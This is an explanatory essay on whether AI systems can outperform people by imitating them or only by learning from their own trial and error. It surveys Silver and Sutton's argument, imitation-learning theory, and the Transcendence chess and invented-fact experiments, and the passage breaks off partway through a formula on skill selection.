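# Can AI exceed human performance by imitating people, or only by teaching itself?

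## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Machine-learning systems learn mainly from records of what people have done and from the results of their own attempts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from human writing. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned entirely by playing against itself. Researchers disagree about whether a system can surpass people by copying them, or only through trial and error.

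In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for learning by trial and error. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on this kind of learning. They wrote that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, but that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had made a similar but more cautious claim eight years earlier in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. They wrote that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner", citing a 1984 book on expert systems, which are programs that engineers build from rules supplied by specialists.

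The sentence from 2025 is narrower than it looks. It combines a report about the past with a forecast. It concerns only imitation, so a system that adds trial and error to human data is not a counterexample, and "many" topics allows for exceptions. Later, Silver and Sutton write without hedging that training centred on human data has imposed a new ceiling, because agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". An imitator that outperformed every human in one field would refute the unhedged claim but not the hedged one.

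### Learning from records, from a coach and from play

A chess program chooses its move in each position by following a rule called its *policy*. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a probability for each legal move. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, which changes these probabilities.

One way to train the network is from game records. Each record is a *demonstration*, a record of a person doing the task, and the players are the *demonstrators*. At every recorded position the training procedure raises the probability of the move that the person played there. This is *imitation learning*. Write s for a position, a for the move someone played in it, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to that move. The procedure then looks for the policy that makes

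average of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

as large as possible. The result of the game appears nowhere in that quantity. A beginner's blunder counts for as much as a champion's winning move, unless somebody filters the records first.

*Next-word prediction* applies the same procedure to text instead of chess. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the data. Developers of language models call this stage *pre-training*, and it is the largest case of imitation learning.

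A coach can instead mark the program's proposed moves as good or bad, and training then makes the moves with good marks more probable. *Instruction* means all human guidance other than demonstrations, including marks, corrections and ratings.

The program can also learn by playing. After each game it receives a number called the *reward*, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes actions leading to higher reward more probable. If the opponent is a copy of the program, the method is *self-play*. The procedure looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, regardless of what people would have played in the same position. Silver and Sutton define RL more loosely, as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error through any kind of adaptation. Their definition includes a language model that changes its approach after its code fails, even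 if its weights stay fixed. By that definition, even a model trained only on human text can learn a little from experience, so the line between the two camps depends somewhat on how RL is defined.

Training on a coach's marks is also RL, since the marks can serve as the reward. What matters to Silver and Sutton is where the reward comes from. A coach who marks a move before the game's outcome is known is prejudging it. A *grounded* reward comes from the outcome in the environment. Suppose the coach mistakes a sound queen sacrifice for a blunder. A program that learns from her marks will stop sacrificing its queen, while one that learns from results can discover that the sacrifice wins. Grounded rewards can still come from people. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, someone eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who judged the recipe before anyone baked it would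 be prejudging it.

### What people supply

People can therefore give a learning system four different things, and a system that doesn't use one of them may rely heavily on another.

| What people supply | In the chess example | In AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Records of human games | None |
| Instruction | A coach's marks and corrections | None |
| Rules or simulator | The legal moves, and software that updates the board | The rules of Go, with the legal moves in each position |
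| Reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | The same, under a scoring rule that the designers chose |

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero used no human data, guidance or domain knowledge "beyond game rules", and they listed what that exception covered. They gave the program the full rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves and score any finished game. They capped games at 722 moves. They scored training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules because the scoring that people use gives no well-defined result when play stops before the boundaries of territory are resolved. They formatted the network's input as a 19-by-19 grid to match the board, and they used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the rules of Go.

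None of this amounts to advice about good moves. Without it, though, there would have been no games to learn from and no winner to reward. Most problems outside games come with neither a complete set of rules nor an agreed final score, and there the two lower rows of the table can be the hard part. (People also design the network and the learning procedure, but they do that for imitators and self-taught systems alike.)

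A much older program, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, shows how much depends on the reward. Samuel, who worked at IBM, described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The more ambitious version looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of board features. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. During self-play, one copy, Alpha, kept adjusting its weights so that its score for the present position came closer to the score it got by looking ahead. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and copied Alpha's when Alpha had done well enough.

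Samuel fixed one term that learning did not adjust, which treated having more pieces than the opponent as good. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task. Similarly, if somebody swapped AlphaGo Zero's +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it would train itself without any human games to lose at Go.

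The question of whether a machine can produce anything its makers did not put into it is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843, in her notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that the machine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Samuel's checkers program looked like a counterexample, since it needed only eight or ten hours of playing time to learn to beat him. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used checkers programs as a counterexample in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody has put in, and held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Samuel defended the popular view in the same journal that September. In the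 abridged text given by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", malfunctions aside, and that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer or follow from them. The two men were partly addressing different questions, since Wiener's evidence was about the quality and originality of the play, whereas Samuel was writing about where the aims and procedures came from. Samuel had put in the rules, the aim and the list of features, but the weights the program used to beat him came from the games it played. The program therefore contradicts Lovelace's remark if the remark is about the limits of a machine's skill, but not if it is about purposes.

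### Better than whom, and by when

"Human performance" can mean the level of an average person, of the best individual, of the best group working together, or of people who have as much time and as many tools as they want. These levels are far apart. A chess program that beats nearly everyone may still lose to the champion, and one that beats the champion in an ordinary game may lose to a team that spends a week on each position with a database and a computer.

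Samuel's checkers program fared differently against almost every level of player. By 1959 it could beat Samuel himself, and he concluded that learning schemes could now be built to "greatly outperform an average person". In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players, and the win became major news. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes Jonathan Schaeffer's history of computer checkers, Nealey had not yet won the state title. The game was a draw until he made a losing move. The program then blundered too, but he missed the chance to draw. In a six-game rematch by post, which let Nealey study the positions at home, he won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, each played the program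 four times and won every game.

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, wrote that his program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checker masters. Whether a machine had surpassed people at checkers in those years depended on which people it was compared with.

The dispute over imitation is similarly loose about what counts as human performance. Silver and Sutton look forward to capabilities that "surpass those possessed by any human", which compares AI with the best individual. When they write that agents trained on human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, they compare AI with everything humanity has worked out, which is far more than any individual knows. A system that had only absorbed what chemists, tax lawyers and chess masters know would have a wider range than any single person but add nothing to human knowledge.

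A *ceiling* is a level that a training method cannot exceed however much data or computation it gets. A method's progress can slow even if it has no ceiling. Suppose a chess imitator's error rate halves each time its trainers collect ten times as many game records. Each added record then helps less than the one before, but with enough records the error rate could get as close to zero as the trainers wanted. If the records run out, the program stops improving because it lacks data, not because it has reached a ceiling. By then it may have passed the best human player or still be far behind.

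Silver and Sutton write about both a slowdown and a ceiling. They say that the best sources of human data have mostly been used up or soon will be, and that progress from training on such data is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurement. A slowdown would be a good reason to look for another source of data, as they recommend. But it would be little evidence about whether AI that imitates people can exceed them, so they need a separate argument for a ceiling.

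### The two arguments

The case against imitation can be stated as four premises. Silver and Sutton do not number their premises, and someone could share their view without relying on all four.

**The ceiling argument**

1. A system trained on demonstrations learns the behaviour of its demonstrators.
2. A copy of behaviour cannot do better than the best demonstrator.
3. Nothing that happens after training adds competence.
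4. The data hold nothing beyond human knowledge.

Therefore the system cannot exceed human performance.

Applied to chess, the argument assumes that the network learns to make the moves people make and learns nothing else useful. Even a perfect copy of the world champion would only equal the champion. The argument also assumes that the trained network would not improve if it had time to look ahead or went on to practise, and that the game records contain no good ideas beyond those that individual players already had. Each premise rules out one way an imitator might surpass people, so the argument fails if any of them is false.

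The premises also imply different limits. If a copy cannot beat its original, a program that imitates people can be at most as good as the best single player in the records. If the problem is instead that the data hold only what people know, the program is limited to what all the players know between them, which could be enough to beat every one of them.

The case for self-taught systems needs three premises.

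**The self-teaching argument**

1. The learner's data improve as the learner does.
2. The learner's reward does not depend on human judgement.
3. What worked in games carries over to open problems.

Therefore a self-taught system has no human ceiling.

Self-play in chess fits the opening premise well. As the program gets stronger, so do the copy it plays against and the games it learns from, whereas a fixed stock of human records doesn't improve. Silver and Sutton argue more generally that a stronger agent will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this reasoning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes the plan as "no pre-training, no human data".

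It is easy to make a reward independent of human judgement in chess, where checkmate decides the game, but harder outside games. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and having a neural network turn it into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then correct the reward over time, so the reward would again depend partly on human judgement. Silver and Sutton count this feedback as grounded because the user reports on consequences she has lived through, but she can still be wrong about what did her good.

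The two arguments are independent, so refuting one does not prove the other. Imitators might surpass people while self-taught systems stall because they lack a usable reward. Both might also surpass people, by different methods and in different fields.

The premise that methods will carry over from games is the most demanding of the seven, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. They write that earlier game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" between closed problems with one precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. They think agents can now cross it by acting in the real world and drawing rewards from what they measure there. Samuel had met the same gap in 1959. One of his requirements for an activity his methods could work on was a set of definite and known rules. Games meet this requirement, he wrote, but unfortunately "many problems of economic importance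 do not".

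## The argument that an imitator cannot outperform the people it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, Proposition 1) proves in a few lines that an idealised imitator cannot outperform what it imitates. Sutton's case against imitation instead concerns what a learner can know, and the two arguments imply very different limits on an imitator's performance.

### With unlimited data, the imitator becomes an average

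Researchers usually take the average log-probability that imitation learning maximises, put a minus sign in front of it and minimise the result, which they call the *cross-entropy*. For a single situation, let p(y) be the share of demonstrators' choices that go to output y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to y. The cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y), summed over all possible outputs y.

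The cross-entropy is smallest when the model's distribution q equals the human distribution p. Suppose that in some chess position people move the knight 70% of the time and the bishop 30% of the time. A model that gives the knight 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.61. Even if the knight move wins and the bishop move loses, raising the knight to 90% worsens the cross-entropy to 0.76, and raising it to 100% makes it infinite, because the model then gives no probability to a move that people play.

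Now suppose there are k demonstrators with policies f₁, …, f_k, and each is equally likely to have supplied the record for any situation x. With unlimited data, and a network that can represent any policy, the trained policy f̂ is their average:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Let r(x, y) be the reward for output y in situation x. A policy's expected reward in that situation is Σ f(y|x) r(x, y), a sum in which each reward counts in proportion to the policy's probability of earning it. Expected reward is therefore *linear* in the policy, which means that mixing policies in some proportion mixes their expected rewards in the same proportion. Writing R(f) for the expected reward averaged over all the test situations gives

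R(f̂) = (1/k) [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ the largest R(fᵢ),

since an average cannot exceed its largest member.

With two demonstrators who score 0.5 and 0.7, the imitator scores 0.6, as if it tossed a coin in every situation to decide whom to copy. The theorem is stronger than the premise that a copy cannot do better than the best demonstrator, because the imitator equals the best only if all the demonstrators are equally good. With nine demonstrators at 0.5 and one at 0.7, it scores 0.52. Its trainers could raise that to 0.7 by discarding the nine weaker demonstrators' records, but they could not raise it further.

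### Where real systems depart from the assumptions

The proof assumes that the system chooses outputs with exactly the probabilities it learned. Developers often use *low-temperature sampling* instead, which makes a model choose its most probable outputs more often than it learned to. In the chess position above, a low-temperature player moves the knight almost every time. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the popular move is the good one. Either way, the imitator is no longer the average of its demonstrators, and at low temperature some of the chess programs that Zhang and colleagues trained outplayed everyone whose games they learned from.

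The proof also weights all demonstrators equally in every situation. The result would still hold if the weights were unequal but constant. If the 0.7 player supplied three quarters of the records in every situation, the imitator would score 0.65, still below 0.7. But the result can fail if the weights change from one situation to another. Suppose that Anna is strong in openings and Ben in endgames, and that the two phases count equally.

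| Player | Openings | Endgames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Imitator trained on equal shares of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Imitator trained on Anna's openings and Ben's endgames | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The imitator in the last row beats both players with the same training procedure and sampling. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator might surpass its demonstrators without equal weighting, but leave the analysis to later work. Human writing is unequally weighted in the same way, since chemists write most of the chemistry and tax lawyers most of the tax law. A model that imitates all of it could beat any one author on the two subjects combined, though it probably wouldn't beat the chemists at chemistry.

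The theorem further assumes that all demonstrators are scored on the same situations as the imitator, and that these situations can all occur in the training data. In chess, this assumption soon fails. There are so many possible games that after about move 15, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the records are very unlikely to include the position on the board. The network then has no recorded choices to average and must extrapolate from similar positions. The theorem does not cover whether it does this well or badly. Real networks also have limited size and data, so they may fail to learn some of the demonstrators' skill or some of their mistakes.

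### Why plain imitation often does worse than its source

Proposition 1 assumes that the test situations are fixed. In a game or on a road, however, each action affects the next situation, so a small error can lead an imitator into a situation its demonstrator never faced. If the imitator has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 200 steps, it is about 13%.

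*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the gap between an imitator's performance and its demonstrator's can grow with the square of the task's length. If the imitator errs at rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and each of the task's T steps incurs a loss between 0 and 1, the imitator's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. The gap can grow this fast because a longer task offers more chances to make a first mistake and also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. An imitator that has an error rate of 0.1% and never recovers from a mistake loses, on average, about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 19 steps of a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately, it would lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 steps, respectively.

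Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the effect in two video games. They trained a program to imitate a person's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle, because its training examples included no jumps from that position.

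Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive while the expert indicates what he would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner then trains on these corrections and the original records. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger adds instruction to demonstrations, but it still trains the learner to do what the expert would do, so it helps only where the learner does worse than the expert.

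The quadratic bound became a standard argument against plain imitation on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that quadratic growth isn't inherent in imitation. Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate ε as given, whereas Foster and colleagues worked out how the error behaves when a learner minimises cross-entropy on n complete records. They found that the chance of the imitator departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a run falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is. A longer record in effect gives the network more examples of the same policy, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer.

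For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, their guarantee is

demonstrator's expected reward − imitator's expected reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The bound depends on the length of the task only through R. If a run can earn at most 1 in total, such as 1 for winning a game, the bound does not change with length. If every step can earn up to 1, the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

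Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The imitators' shortfall did not grow as the tasks got longer. In small experiments with text, the shortfall also mostly did not depend on length, though the results were less clear.

The guarantee holds only if the learner uses one set of weights for all steps, as language models do, and the policies it chooses among include the demonstrator's. People also vary what they do in the same situation. For demonstrators who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of records needed still grows with the square of the task's length in the worst case.

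*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such conditions matter by studying language models too small to represent everything in their training text. It measures error as a squared distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. Even with unlimited data, next-word prediction can produce a model whose error exceeds the best available model's by a factor that grows with the length of the text. In the worst case, no change to the word-by-word objective can make that factor grow more slowly than in proportion to the length. A different statistical method avoids the growth in principle, but it requires an impractical amount of computation.

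The kart program may have had this problem too. It computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel values, which probably could not reproduce everything the person did.

The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces and angles, that an imitator can approximate but never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system would settle down if left alone. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The expert's corrections for one system destabilise the other, so whichever corrections the learner copies will destabilise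 one of them.

These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the flat results for the walking robot. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that imitators can avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. But they proved that if the physical system is itself unstable, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

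*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents from another system's outputs, still says that the student's errors can grow quadratically with the task's length unless it also gets supervision in the situations it reaches itself. That is correct as a worst case, but Foster and colleagues' results show that a task's length alone is not enough to conclude that an imitator will fail at it.

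All of this work concerns how far an imitator falls below its demonstrator, and none of it establishes human performance as the limit. Where Foster and colleagues' conditions hold, more records close the gap, so the shortfall comes from a lack of data. In the kart game, more laps of the same kind did not help, and the plain imitator stopped improving well below the level of the person it copied.

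### Sutton's argument that imitation has no ground truth

Sutton's objection would apply even to an imitator that made no copying errors. He argued in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that large language models have no ground truth, because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. They learn what a person did in some situation and, implicitly, that they should do the same. For a reinforcement learner, the right action is the one that brings reward, so it can take people's advice as a first guess and check it. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good *prior*, a starting point that later experience can refine. Sutton replied that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that the language-model framework contains no such truth.

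Patel objected that next-word prediction can be checked, since the model predicts the next word and adjusts when the actual word differs. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action rather than the world's response to it. This fairly describes a model writing a reply. It fits less well when the text reports an event, because the next word in a laboratory's record of a measurement depends partly on the instrument's reading.

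Sutton is right about the training signal, which is why the chess imitator above gives 30% of its probability to a bishop move even if that move loses. But a learner can acquire true beliefs without being able to check them. Chess players' habits reflect years of winning and losing, and someone who copies those habits benefits from that experience without seeing the result of any game.

Patel raised a similar case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps that no individual could work out alone, so the young learn it by imitating their elders, whose methods come from what earlier generations tried. Sutton said he agreed, though he called such imitation a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning.

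If he accepts that, the lack of ground truth can't mean that imitators acquire no knowledge. A narrower problem remains, which is that a young hunter who copies everything will copy a useless ritual as faithfully as the way of preparing the bait, and copying won't show him which of them helps him catch seals. To find out, he has to leave something out and see what happens.

Sutton also made an exception for mathematics. When Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like computation. He said a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This exception seems to conflict with *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where Silver and Sutton list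 new theorems among the insights that existing human data cannot capture. Human data contain the axioms from which a new theorem follows, even though they may not contain the theorem itself.

### A system trained on the thought of an earlier age

Silver and Sutton support their view with a thought experiment. A system that learned to reason from human thoughts and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. One from 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God, one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics, and one from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. They argue that people moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds based on the results. They conclude that even a sophisticated system will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge" if it never tests its ideas against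 the world.

The four cases differ in how accurate they are. Belief in spirits was a mistake about how the physical world works. Newtonian mechanics is still accurate enough for most everyday problems, and quantum mechanics is still current physics. An imitator that learned either theory would have learned much that is true. The later examples therefore show that knowledge at any date is incomplete, which is a weaker objection than the claim that imitators absorb fallacies.

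An obvious objection is that human records contain not only prevailing opinions but also experiments, corrections and refutations, and sometimes evidence against the views of the people who wrote them. Tycho Brahe believed that the Sun circled the Earth, but Johannes Kepler used Tycho's observations of Mars to work out that the planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse. The records of 1600 therefore already contained evidence against the astronomy of the time, and a reader could go beyond what anyone then knew without making a new observation.

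This counts against the premise that the data hold nothing beyond human knowledge, but it doesn't show that plain imitation can exceed human performance. The astronomers of 1600 described orbits using circles, so a model that faithfully reproduced their writing would do the same. Kepler found the ellipse through years of calculation, and an imitator would need some comparable way of analyzing the records.

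The objection is stronger where people have already drawn the conclusion. Modern text contains both old beliefs about spirits and the reasons people abandoned them, so a system trained on it doesn't need to repeat the experiments. It also contains many examples of people giving up a theory after a bad result, and a model could imitate that habit when someone shows it a new result.

The thought experiment is strongest on questions that nobody has tested. Nothing written 5,000 years ago recorded what light from a heated gas looks like through a prism, and no amount of reading or reasoning could have supplied that measurement. But a system does not have to learn by trial and error to get that knowledge. Someone has to run the experiment, but a person could do it and add the result to the records that the next imitator learns from.

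### How much the argument establishes

Proposition 1 limits an imitator to the demonstrators' average performance if its assumptions hold. An imitator that beats its best demonstrator must therefore violate at least one assumption. It might sample from a different distribution than the one it learned, draw on different people in different situations, or generalise well to situations that the records don't cover. Deployed language models do all of these to some degree, so the proposition cannot show that they are limited to human performance.

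Sutton's ground-truth argument and the thought experiment also suggest a limit, but a much higher one, which is what can be worked out from everything people have recorded. Neither argument shows how far that goes beyond what people have already worked out.

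## How a system trained only on demonstrations can outperform its demonstrators

### Leaving out random mistakes

In a certain kind of position, a chess player plays the best move 60% of the time and each of four worse moves 10% of the time. An imitator trained on enough of her games learns all five percentages. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it plays as well as she does. But if it always picks the most likely move, it plays the best move every time, even though nobody has told it which move is best.

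Low-temperature sampling covers the range between these two. The usual method raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the *temperature*, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the best move's share rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or 90%, and at τ = 0.25 it rises to 99.7%. The network's weights stay the same, so the whole improvement comes after training, which contradicts the premise that nothing after training adds competence.

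The method makes play worse when many people make the same mistake. If 55% of players choose the same wrong move and the other 45% find the right one, a model that copies their choices in proportion is right 45% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move is always wrong. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator beats all its demonstrators at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most likely choice gets a higher average reward than the best demonstrator does. This holds, for example, when a single demonstrator plays a fixed share of moves at random and the rest perfectly.

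### Formulas that imitate human judges

Psychologists were studying a similar effect in human judgment decades before language models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. Each formula imitated only the psychologist's ratings, because Goldberg didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit it.

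He then measured how well the psychologists and the formulas agreed with the diagnoses. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Psychologists | Formulas imitating them |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A tired, bored or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas a formula always rates them the same way. The formula that imitated the averaged ratings did no better than those ratings, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

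A formula also loses something, since a psychologist may notice patterns that no weighted sum can express. The algebra that Goldberg used separates the two effects:

psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + N

formula's correlation with the diagnoses = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is the correlation that the best possible weighted sum would achieve, and G is the agreement between that sum and the psychologist's formula. Rₛ is the correlation between the formula and the psychologist's own ratings, and N is the contribution of any skill that a weighted sum can't capture. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and multiplying them gives the formula's correlation of 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so inconsistency lowered the psychologist's own correlation to about 0.24, and the uncaptured skill raised it to about 0.28. An imitator of this kind beats its demonstrator when removing the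 demonstrator's errors improves accuracy more than losing the uncaptured skill reduces it.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives reasons to doubt that the formulas had distilled the psychologists' expertise. The formulas beat 26 of the 29 psychologists, but formulas with random weights did almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.30, provided that each score counted in the right direction. Equal weights did better still, at 0.34, and also beat the imitating formulas in the four other studies that Dawes compared. He concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at adding them up. Much of the formulas' advantage over the psychologists therefore came from adding consistently, which almost any formula would have done.

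The advantage is also smaller for experts than for beginners. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies with 1,110 formulas of this kind. The formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may have been no gain for experts. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the tasks raised the overall estimate to 0.23. Even so, imitating one skilled person consistently is not a reliable way to perform much better than that person.

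### Pooling many people's answers

An imitator trained on one person's demonstrations can avoid only the mistakes that person makes inconsistently. If it learns from many people, it can also avoid mistakes that one of them makes every time, as long as the others make different ones.

If 11 judges answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. An imitator trained on their answers learns what share of them said yes to each question. At a temperature of 1, it answers as if it had picked one judge at random, so it is right 60% of the time, but at a low temperature it gives the majority's answer and is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, the imitator would be right about 98% of the time at the low temperature.

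The result depends on the judges' accuracy and their independence. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time. If all 11 learned their answers from the same textbook, their vote is no more accurate than one judge's.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if far fewer than half of the demonstrators give it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with a large set of invented facts. They kept the structure of a database of real-world facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a language model could not have learned the facts in pre-training. They then gave each of several simulated experts its own copy of the facts, in which some were correct and the rest contained a randomly chosen wrong name of the right type, such as the wrong country.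 They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 10 million short paragraphs generated from these copies.

With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. When it instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities (τ = 1), it was only about as accurate as a single expert. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. Abreu and colleagues call this mechanism *skill denoising*. It worked so well because they had made the experts' errors independent, which people's errors often aren't.

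### Chess programs trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues had tested the same mechanism on real people's games. They trained three networks called ChessFormer, with 50 million weights each, on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The networks were trained on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They were given the games as text, without a board or the rules. The text included each game's result, but training did not reward the networks for winning.

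The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels. At temperature τ = 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most likely move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. (Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues put the 1000 network at about 1450.) By the usual rating formula, a player at that level would score more than 90 points in 100 games against the strongest player in the 1000 network's training data. At τ = 1, neither network outplayed its best demonstrators, and the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not do so at any temperature.

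The improvement came mostly from a few positions. The researchers analysed 100 games that the 1000 network played against Stockfish's lowest level, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits their explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one.

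Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed because its demonstrators were too alike. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions, and found the most variation in the games of players rated up to 1000 and the least in those of players rated up to 1500. In their view, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. That gap comes from knowledge that most 1500-rated players lack, so a vote among them cannot supply it.

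Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing from text alone, may not be able to get much better than about 1500 by imitating people. All three networks ended up at about that level or below, and three results can't rule this out. The experiments with invented facts support the general point about diversity, since accuracy in them rose with the number of experts who made different mistakes.

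A rating of 1500 is also far from expert play. On the same scale, Zhang and colleagues rated Stockfish's levels 1, 3 and 5 at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A 1500-rated player could expect to score only two or three points in 100 games against level 5, which is far below the engine's full strength. The experiment therefore shows that an imitator can beat all of its demonstrators, but it is little evidence that one can beat the best humans. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

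### Learning from each person where that person is strong

Voting treats everyone alike, although people are usually good at different things. The imitator trained on Anna's openings and Ben's endgames beat both players without a lower temperature, because its records came from whoever was stronger in each phase. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. For two demonstrators, a and b, they show that the imitator can beat both only if

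the average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) over the test situations is greater than 0.

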